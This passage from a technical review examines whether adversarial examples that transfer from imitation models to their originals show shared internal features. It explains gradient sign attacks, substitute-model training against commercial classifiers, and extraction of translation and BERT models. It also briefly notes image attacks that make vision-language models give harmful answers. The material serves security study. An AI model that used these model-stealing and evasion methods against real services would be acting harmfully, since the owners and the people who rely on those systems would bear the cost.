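# Adversarial transfer between imitation models and their originals as evidence of shared computation

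## Adversarial examples, imitation models and the meanings of "shared computation"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an image altered to mislead one model is also misclassified by a second model that was not used to make it.

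An imitation model, or imitator, learns its task from the answers of another model, the original. Adversarial examples crafted on an imitator frequently fool the original. This may be because the imitator learned more than the original's answers, so that the two models now work in the same way internally. Or the models may only give similar outputs, including wrong ones, without necessarily computing them in the same way.

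An attacker who cannot see inside a model can build an imitator and test attacks on it first. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that more adversarial examples transfer when the imitator matches the original more closely. Companies that suspect a rival of training on their model's answers want evidence of the rival model's origin. An agent built to cooperate only with agents that decide the way it does would need a way to identify them.

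### How a gradient attack works

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, a number that is near zero when the model gives the correct class a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights describes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

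Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, J the loss and x* the adversarial example. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε.

A classifier with four inputs is enough to show how this works. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The correct answer for the input below is "yes", so the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)).

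| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Unaltered input x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 ("yes") |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.85 | 0.43 | −1.28 | 0.85 | |
| Sign of the gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| x* with ε = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 ("no") |

No input changed by more than 0.1, but the score fell by 0.8, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (0.1 × 8). With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by εmn, so a tiny ε can produce a large shift in an image with many thousands of pixels. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

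Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

For a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change of a given size. For a deep network, the gradient describes the network's behaviour only near the input, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the method still succeeds because deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation on networks that are exactly linear within separate regions of the input space. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the attack's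 direction than along a random one. These results cast doubt on the explanation, although the attack does work.

The other common distinction is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also separates white-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's weights, from black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only outputs. The gradient sign method needs the weights, so transfer matters a great deal to attackers who lack them.

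### The discovery of transfer

Deliberate attacks on learned classifiers go back at least to 2004, when researchers altered e-mails to get past spam filters, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported that these examples transfer between deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had expected the exact form of such tiny changes to the input to be an accident of each training run.

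To test transfer between networks trained on different images, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and one network on the second, then crafted adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the others. When two networks had no training images in common, each misclassified between 5.1% and 8.2% of the examples crafted on the other. This is a weak effect, since the networks already got about 2% of unaltered test images wrong, but random noise of the same size produced errors on only 2.2% to 2.6%. When they increased the average change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1, transfer between the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while the error rate from noise stayed below 3%.

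In the pair that shared a training half, 98% of examples transferred in one direction and 96% in the other when the changes were enlarged. With the smaller changes, transfer depended more on direction, at 26.2% one way and 6.25% the other. These were small networks on an easy task, so the percentages will not carry over to modern models. None of the networks was trained on another's outputs, so transfer does not require imitation. Because the pair with shared training images showed nearly complete transfer under the enlarged changes, an imitator trained on the same images as its original might show a high transfer rate for that reason alone.

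Goodfellow and colleagues added that fooled models often give the same wrong answer. They crafted examples on a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A classifier of a very different design, which responds only near stored reference points, did so 54.3% of the time.

### Training on another model's answers

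The simplest way to make an imitation model is to collect inputs, record the original model's label for each, and train a new model on those pairs. Attackers do this to obtain a substitute they can inspect. Distillation gives the imitator more information by training it to match the original's probabilities, or sometimes the activity of its intermediate layers.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The original's probabilities contain more information than a label: they show not only that an image is a 2, but also that it looks a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7. The probabilities of the wrong classes are usually too small to influence training, so the method divides the scores by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities. For three classes with scores of 10, 4 and 1, the probabilities are about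 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01% at T = 1. At T = 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%, and the imitator can learn from the ranking of the wrong classes.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST that made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. Part of that gain may come from the extra target reducing overfitting, since the network that made 146 errors was trained without any regularisation. Their second experiment is harder to explain that way. They removed every 3 from the imitator's training images, then raised one parameter, its bias towards answering "3", to the value that worked best on the test set. The imitator recognised 98.6% of the test 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

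Hinton and colleagues define a model's knowledge as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights implement it. Under this definition, an imitator that reproduces the mapping has all of the original's knowledge, but this does not show that it has also acquired the original's internal features.

Researchers usually measure how well an imitator reproduces the mapping by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same output as the original. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful imitator also repeats the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call the limiting case, in which the two models give the same output on every possible input, functional equivalence.

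Fidelity has to be measured against a baseline, because two models can agree often even if neither copied the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The best and the worst can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the best and the middle one must agree on at least 70%. The paper's remedy is to train a second imitator, by the same procedure, on an unrelated original, and to check whether the first imitator agrees with its original more often than the second imitator agrees with that same original.

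They also found that high fidelity is surprisingly hard to reach. With small networks and plenty of digit images, imitators matched their originals on over 99% of test images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fidelity was far lower, even though the imitator had the same architecture as the original and so could have copied it perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found fidelity below 100% in every setting tested, and noted that fidelity, which is measured on outputs, is distinct from feature alignment.

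### Four kinds of likeness

A model's representation of an input is the numbers that the input produces in the model's intermediate layers. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes and that the output depends on. A car classifier, for example, might rely on the shape of the car body or on the stretch of road behind it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the "what" of a prediction, here the label "car", from the "how", here the feature the classifier relies on.

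"Shared computation" can then refer to any of these:

- agreement on ordinary inputs, of the sort the models meet in normal use
- agreement on nearby altered inputs, which differ from ordinary ones by a small, deliberate change
- shared features, meaning that the two models encode and use the same properties of the input
- common descent, meaning that one model learned from the other

They come apart more easily than one might expect.

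Two models can agree on every ordinary input while computing their answers differently. Suppose every ordinary input consists of two equal numbers. One model answers "yes" when the first number exceeds 0.5, and the other does so when the second number exceeds 0.5. They always agree on these inputs, but changing (0.55, 0.55) to (0.45, 0.55) changes only the first model's answer.

Trained networks show a milder version of this. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained imitators of one clothing-image classifier on its labels, varying only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. The imitators agreed with each other on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples crafted on the original. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data raised agreement on the adversarial examples to only 73.6%.

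Two networks can agree on altered inputs without sharing features. As a trivial example, reordering the neurons in a layer changes the representation but not the outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove something stronger for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and its representation of x is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, preserves the output on every input, altered or not. It also preserves the gradients an attacker would use, but it can stretch and shear the representation a great deal. The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, provided the last layer cancels it. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved a task perfectly while the hidden representations of its items, when plotted, formed the outline of an elephant.

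*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw exactly the same skull but differ greatly inside. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's entire behaviour. An open-ended evolutionary search produced the first network, and the researchers trained the second to draw the same picture using standard gradient methods. The evolved network had a largely modular internal structure, while in the trained one the same regularities were scattered across disconnected, interfering pieces. The second network is in effect an imitator that learned from the first one's complete output, so the pair also has common descent. However, this is a toy domain, and evolution is an unusual way to make an original. The case shows that an imitator can differ this much internally from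 its original, but it doesn't show how often this happens when both models come from ordinary training.

Networks can also share features without common descent. Braun and colleagues show that among all the weights that solve a given task, those with the smallest total size have a hidden layer whose geometry depends only on the training data. Two such networks would therefore have the same pattern of similarities between their representations of the inputs, even if they were trained independently. Real training only tends towards small weights, so the theorem describes an ideal case. Common descent also guarantees little by itself. The imitation models that Stanton and colleagues trained fell far short of their originals even on ordinary images.

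Shared features is the hardest of the four to define, because the definition depends on which differences one ignores. The survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, lists six families of transformations that various measures ignore. A measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation treats the two networks related by Q as identical, but one that ignores only rotations and reflections usually does not. Whether similar representations imply similar function also depends on the definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar when they are equally useful for reconstructing the input, and derives that they must then be equally useful for every task computed from the input. Braun and colleagues hold that identical representations can support different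 functions. Both are right, because the first result concerns what someone could read out of a representation and the second concerns what a network's own last layer does with it.

A transfer test directly examines only one of the four meanings, agreement on nearby altered inputs, and only partly. An untargeted test records that both models were wrong, even if they gave different wrong labels, and it samples only directions chosen using one model's gradient. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard (in general, intractable for large networks), even with access to both sets of weights. Any claim about features or descent is an inference from this sample of behaviour and needs further premises.

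## How a substitute model is trained and its adversarial examples transferred

An attacker who sees only a classifier's answers cannot compute its gradients, but can train a substitute model and use the substitute's gradients instead. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) demonstrated this against classifiers on commercial services. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the original classifier and receives labels, with no access to its probabilities, weights, architecture or training data. The attacker then trains the substitute on those inputs and labels, crafts adversarial examples against it and sends them to the original.

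### Building the substitute

The hard part is choosing which inputs to query. Labels for every possible input would reveal the whole input-output map, but there are 256^784 possible 28 × 28 images with 256 shades of grey, which is too many to query. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries, the substitutes did not learn the task, probably because noise is so unlike real inputs.

Their method starts from a small seed set, for example ten images of each digit, and repeats three steps:

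1. Ask the original for the label of every new input in the set.
2. Train a substitute from scratch on the labelled set.
3. Add one altered copy of each input to the set, and return to the first step.

The alteration is called Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian of the substitute F at an input x is a table of derivatives. Its row for a given class shows how the probability of that class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If S is the current set and O(x) is the original's label for x, the next set is

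S_next = S ∪ {x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x in S}

where J_F(x)[O(x)] is the row for the label O(x) and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The aim is to place new queries along directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, since the attacker needs more labels there to trace the original's decision boundary.

This step is the gradient sign attack with its direction reversed. The four-input classifier from the earlier example has weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, and its input is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6). With λ = 0.1, the new query is (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), and the score rises from 0.3 to 1.1. With λ = −0.1, the new query is (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7), which is the adversarial example in the table.

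Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds made the substitute match the original more closely. After nine rounds, a substitute for a digit-reading network agreed with that network on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% without the switching. In rounds with a negative λ, the attacker has the original label the substitute's own adversarial examples, then trains the substitute on those labels. Because the substitute learns directly how the original classifies altered inputs, agreement on such inputs need not come from shared features.

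Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds, with one query for each input. A hundred seeds become 6,400 inputs after six rounds. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries, which could be expensive and easy to notice.

To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. After σ ordinary rounds, they altered only κ randomly chosen inputs per round, so n seeds and ρ rounds take n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries in total. With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries. With reservoir sampling, the substitute's agreement with the digit-reading network fell from 89.28% to 82.90%.

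### The tests on commercial services

MetaMind was an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later they could query a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. So they attacked a model the service had trained for them, rather than one of the company's own products, and they did not see how it was trained.

The researchers built two substitutes for MetaMind's classifier. The first started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds. The second started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached 67.00%. They then used each substitute to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images with the gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images altered using the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered using the second.

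The trackpad substitute was a poor copy. If the original is right on about 95% of images and the substitute on 67%, they must disagree on at least 28%. The substitute's adversarial examples still fooled the original nearly as often as those from the better substitute, so a high transfer rate doesn't require high fidelity, at least with changes this large. As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled more of the altered digits as 4 or 8, whatever digit they had shown. At ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8, so part of the transfer rate may come from large changes pushing all images towards a few labels.

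Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on similar services from Amazon and Google, each with about 92% accuracy. To attack them, they used two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that turns its scores into probabilities. The table gives the share of altered test images that each original misclassified at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
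|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with reservoir sampling and sign switching | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The figures of 96.19% and 88.94% for 800 queries became the paper's best-known results. They are good evidence that the attack needed few queries, but weak evidence about imitation, because Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, and such models are easy to fool. In Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), *Transferability in Machine Learning*, logistic regressions trained on separate sets of digits, without any imitation, misclassified more than 94% of each other's adversarial examples at the same ε.

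A harder test used photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers trained the original themselves and built three substitutes from 500 or 1,000 seed images. At ε = 0.3, the original misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples.

### Accuracy, fidelity and transfer

Papernot and colleagues concluded from the traffic-sign test that a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate are not strongly correlated. Two of the substitutes were 71.42% accurate and the third only 60.12%, yet examples from the third transferred at least as well as those from the other two. Three substitutes are too few to support a general claim.

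In a larger comparison in the same paper, nine substitutes with different architectures imitated one digit classifier. Their accuracies ranged from 68.99% to 82.81%, and their transfer rates at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The paper gives no correlation between accuracy and transfer rate, but the correlation calculated from its figures is strong, at about 0.88.

Most of that correlation seems to come from architecture. The substitute with the highest accuracy and transfer rate had the same architecture as the original. The three lowest on both measures had no convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across the whole image and work well for image tasks. Among the remaining five, the correlation is −0.26. Those five differ in accuracy by less than five percentage points, so the figure means little by itself, but it suggests that a suitable architecture raised both accuracy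 and transfer.

These comparisons measure the substitute's accuracy, not its fidelity to the original. The two measures are nearly equal when the original is almost always right, as on MNIST, but can differ widely when it isn't. A weak link between accuracy and transfer would therefore not contradict Jagielski and colleagues' finding about closer imitators.

A substitute's own resistance to attack does not predict how useful it is, either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared about ten defended image classifiers, one from each tenth of a robustness ranking. The correlation between a classifier's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. A comparison of so few models could have missed a moderate relationship.

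### Do the substitute and the original have similar gradients?

As a possible explanation for their results, Papernot and colleagues pointed out that the gradient sign method would produce the same adversarial example from two networks that had the same gradient signs for an image. To see whether the substitutes' signs were related to the original's, they computed both on MNIST images. For each pixel, they compared how often both signs were positive with how often that would happen if the signs were independent.

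They summed the differences into a chi-square statistic, which grows as the data depart from independence. The statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for two sets of random signs. Maps showed that agreement was greatest for pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and increased as the substitute went through more rounds of training.

This rules out independence, but it doesn't show that the gradients were very similar, because a test on thousands of images detects even weak dependence. The substitute with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score. The test also used random signs as its baseline rather than a second digit classifier trained on true labels, which might have shown much the same agreement. Papernot and colleagues called the argument an intuition.

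Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. None of the networks imitated another. Adversarial examples transferred well between them, although for most images two networks' gradients were nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them was close to 0).

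Both findings can be true. In an image of about 150,000 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 or less, so a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero but be about ten times larger than expected by chance. Liu and colleagues also plotted the networks' decision boundaries around an image and found that they were close together. A change to the image can therefore cross both boundaries even if it follows the steepest direction for only one network.

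A test of defences gives more direct evidence that transfer does not need matching gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 to make it more robust. At ε = 0.3, the trained classifier misclassified 10.12% of the adversarial examples crafted using its own gradients and 38.54% of those crafted on a substitute. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 43.29% and 71.25%.

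Their explanation is that this training flattens the original's output close to each training image, so its gradient there no longer points towards the inputs it gets wrong. The substitute had no such training and kept a useful gradient, and this difference made it a better guide to the original's errors. However, when the defence used examples with ε = 0.3, only 1.31% of the substitute's examples with perturbations of that size succeeded.

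### What else a transfer rate depends on

A transfer rate depends on the attack as well as the pair of models, and the size of the change to the input has a very large effect. With one substitute for a digit classifier, Papernot and colleagues measured a rate of 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found that the maximum change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across twelve papers on model stealing that reported transfer. They concluded that this choice may affect the rate more than the stealing method does, and that researchers cannot use the published rates to rank methods.

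The attacker can also choose how confidently the first model should err, using the parameter κ in the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). At κ = 0, the search can stop as soon as the wrong class has the highest logit, which is the network's score for a class before conversion to a probability. At κ = 20, the search continues until the wrong class's logit is at least 20 points higher than every other class's.

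Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and raised κ, their attack's confidence parameter, from 0. The transfer rate climbed steadily and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20, although neither network had learned from the other. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, which is meant to resist attacks, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

The transfer rate also depends on whether any wrong label counts as a success. Liu and colleagues crafted examples on one ImageNet network at a time and tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples made the second network err, but targeted examples produced the chosen label in only 0% to 4% of cases.

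Targeted transfer is therefore a much stricter test, but it can also occur between independent models. When Liu and colleagues crafted targeted examples on four networks at once, with somewhat larger changes to the inputs, a fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of them.

The direction of transfer can also change the result. In the untargeted test, 89% of the examples crafted on the ResNet-152 network fooled GoogLeNet, but only 61% of those crafted on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152. Sharing is symmetric, so shared features alone cannot explain this gap.

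Papers also use different denominators to calculate the transfer rate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the imitator, and 480 of those 800 also fool the original. The rate is 48% of all altered images, or 60% of those that fooled the imitator. If the original had already misclassified 40 of the 480 before the attacker altered them, excluding those 40 gives 440 of 760, or 58%.

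Studies differ in which images they count. Papernot and colleagues counted every altered test image that the original misclassified, including images it would have got wrong without the alteration. Liu and colleagues used only images that all five networks classified correctly. The formula in *Transferability in Machine Learning* counts the images for which the second model's label changes, whether or not the old label was correct.

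### Later imitation attacks

Attackers can also work without an imitator by estimating the original's gradient from queries on many slightly different versions of an image. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used an ImageNet classifier's probabilities to make it give a chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries per image. When they used only its labels, the median was 2.7 million. A substitute requires queries only during training and can then be used for any number of images, which is one reason imitation attacks remained attractive.

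In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) imitated three commercial translation services. They sent English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained a separate network on each service's German output. On a standard news test, every imitator scored within 0.6 points of its original in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers estimated that the data for one imitator could cost as little as $10.

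They then used the imitators' gradients to choose word replacements. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's system write "22°C". Examples designed to turn one chosen word into its opposite transferred to Google 22% of the time, to Bing 12% and to Systran 23%. These rates are lower than the digit results, but the attack counted as a success only if a particular word changed in a particular way.

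Wallace and colleagues also ran a comparison that the earlier commercial tests lacked, crafting examples on a translation network trained on public human translations. Of these examples, 8.8% transferred to Google, about half the imitator's rate. In a local experiment, 38% of an imitator's examples fooled its original, compared with 11.5% between two networks trained on separate halves of the data. These results suggest that imitation increases transfer. But the local imitator had trained on the same source sentences as its original, while the two comparison networks shared none, so shared training inputs may explain some of the difference.

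In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) imitated text classifiers built on BERT, a language model that anyone can download and adapt. They made adversarial examples by adding typing errors to the words with the largest gradients in the imitator. The original misclassified between 35.5% and 76.5% of these examples, depending on the dataset and the number of queries. For attacks that did not use the imitator's gradients, the range was 16.1% to 67.8%.

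In experiments by He and colleagues, an imitator's accuracy was a poor predictor of how often its adversarial examples transferred to the original. They tested all four pairings of a smaller and a larger version of BERT as original and imitator on a news-classification task. The imitators' accuracies all fell between 89.9% and 91.0%, but the transfer rate was 59.3% when both models were large and 37.2% when a large model imitated a small one. When the original returned only labels instead of probabilities, transfer fell by 8 to 15 percentage points across the four datasets. All these originals and imitators began from public BERT weights, so they may have had features in common before the imitators were trained.

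Other researchers removed the need for real data with data-free extraction, in which a second network, the generator, produces the queries. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the main obstacle is that training the generator requires gradients from the original, which the attacker doesn't have. One workaround is to train several substitutes and reward the generator for inputs on which they disagree. These methods often needed millions of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports comparable imitation with 10,000, using images from a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates pictures from text prompts.

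Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, applied the same idea to adversarial transfer. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a church", trained a substitute on them, and refined it with labels from the original. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they allowed 150,000 queries and changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Their best untargeted attack started from images that the original had classified correctly, and 70.79% of all the examples they created fooled it. The method of Papernot and colleagues reached 10.76% in the same test, which shows that its earlier success depended heavily on easy digits and changes ten times as large.

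In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues raised the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000. The success rate of the substitute's adversarial examples rose from 68.79% to 99.32%, while the substitute's accuracy rose only from 84.22% to 87.8%. Much of that accuracy came from initial training on generated pictures and their class names, which had already brought the substitute to 80.6% on CIFAR-10 before the first query. During this initial training, the success rate of its examples rose for about five passes through the data and then declined, even as accuracy kept improving. So its examples already transferred before it had received any answers from the original to imitate.

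An attack can also seem more effective than it is when training and test data overlap. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) trained substitutes on images collected from the web that did not overlap with the original's ImageNet training data. Attacks that add the same change to every image worked poorly under those conditions.

*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) still uses the 2016 method, as one of four attacks for testing a newer type of network, and measures success by fidelity. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined sets of imitators with similar fidelity to an original, on tables, medical images and text. They found that these imitators could still differ considerably, for example in how fairly they treated different groups of people.

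## The argument from transfer to shared features, and its logical limit

Treating transfer as a sign that an imitator has learned its original's features takes several steps. Written out, the argument is:

1. Adversarial examples crafted on the imitator fool the original at a high rate.
2. These examples work by exploiting particular features that the imitator uses.
3. Such examples would seldom fool a model without those features.
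4. Therefore the imitator and the original share those features.
5. The imitator acquired them by learning from the original's answers.

Each step requires different evidence. Laboratories can measure the transfer rate directly, and two of them can get the same result once they agree on the size of the change to the input, the direction of transfer and the denominator.

Showing that the examples exploit particular features requires access to the imitator's internals. A researcher could locate a feature, suppress it and check whether the examples stop working. The success rate alone can't show this, because a large change to the images may push them towards a few labels regardless of what they depict, as seems to have happened with MetaMind's digit classifier.

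Premise 3 is the hardest to test, because the test requires models known to lack a given feature. Researchers use independently trained models instead, but adversarial examples often fool those too. There are two possible explanations, and both would produce the same transfer rate. Independent models may learn the same features, which is consistent with premise 3 but means that imitation is no longer needed to explain the sharing. Or the examples may fool models that lack the features, in which case premise 3 is false.

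Comparing the two models' representations tests directly for shared features, but it requires both sets of weights, and the argument from transfer matters most to people who don't have them. Showing that imitation was the cause requires a reference model trained on the same inputs with true labels, preferably from the same starting weights.

### The converse argument

The premises above don't allow us to infer from low transfer that two models use different features. Premise 3 concerns models that lack a feature, while this inference needs a claim about models that have it, namely that examples exploiting a feature usually fool every model that uses it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier papers that trace failed transfer to mismatched internals, such as a low linear correlation between two networks' features. That explanation may be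 right in particular cases.

The converse argument, that low transfer shows two models have different features, fails when a model is compared with itself. A model shares every feature with itself, yet a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples misclassified only about a tenth of the examples crafted using its own gradients.

Two models can also encode the same feature but weight it differently. Suppose two car classifiers both detect the road, and both give a photograph a score of 1, where anything above 0 means "car". An attack that hides the road lowers one score by 3 and the other by 0.5, so only one classifier changes its answer. Klabunde and colleagues state the missing premise in general form: different outputs imply different representations at some layer only if differences in the final classification layer can't fully explain the difference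 in outputs.

### Two networks with the same input-output map

The main argument also has to infer shared internals from shared behaviour. Its best possible case is two models that agree on every input, because every adversarial example then transfers between them. Gupta and colleagues worked out how two such models can still differ internally. They wanted to explain why altered images that made one vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) give harmful answers seemed not to work on others, although altered text often did.

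Network A computes a single number,

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a list of output weights. Network B has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. B's output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

which equals A's output on every input. An altered input is just another input, so any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both networks. Braun and colleagues used the same freedom in linear networks, but here φ can be any function, including a deep nonlinear network.

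Someone with access to the internals could add the same vector d directly to each model's representation instead of changing the input. This changes A's output by w · d and B's by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals w · (Qd). The two changes are equal for every d only if Qᵀw = w, meaning A and B have identical output weights. Few invertible matrices Q meet that condition.

For example, let w = (3, 4) and let Q be a 90-degree anticlockwise rotation, which makes B's output weights (4, −3). Suppose A represents an input as (1, 2), and an attack on the input moves this representation by (0.3, 0.4). This is the most damaging move of length 0.5 because it points in the same direction as w.

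| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| Representation of the unaltered input | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Output | 11 | 11 |
| Representation after the attack on the input | (1.3, 2.4) | (2.4, −1.3) |
| Output | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Representation after adding (0.3, 0.4) to it directly | (1.3, 2.4) | (2.3, −0.6) |
| Output | 13.5 | 11 |

The input attack raises both outputs by 2.5. The matching attack on the representation raises A's output by 2.5 and B's by 0.

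For other rotations, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In high dimensions, a random rotation almost always leaves these two vectors nearly at right angles. Gupta and colleagues show that the average size of this share is about √(2/(πH)) in H dimensions. With 512 dimensions this is 0.035, so an attack that raises A's output by 2.5 would typically change B's by about 0.09, lowering it half the time. By their bound, the chance that even a fifth of the effect carries over is below 1 in 10,000. They found a similar contrast between the two kinds of attack in trained image classifiers, but noted that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

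How much this weakens the argument depends on what counts as a feature. B's representation contains the same information as A's, and anyone who knows Q can convert one into the other. If a feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes and the output depends on, then A and B share all their features but express them in different coordinates. The theorem shows that perfect transfer doesn't determine the coordinates, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't determine the features.

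Other pairs of programs differ more deeply. For example, one program can compute x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, while another multiplies x + y by x − y. For x = 3 and y = 2, the first program's intermediate results are 9 and 4, the second's are 5 and 1, and both return 5. The programs agree on every input, so any input that attacks one also attacks the other, but no single matrix converts one program's intermediate results into the other's for all x and y.

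Kumar and colleagues' two skull-drawing networks are a real example of this. Their outputs match everywhere, and the difference shows only when someone interferes with the internals. The researchers found that changing individual weights varied the concepts underlying a picture far more effectively in networks with an organised internal structure, like the evolved one.

### When the function does fix the weights

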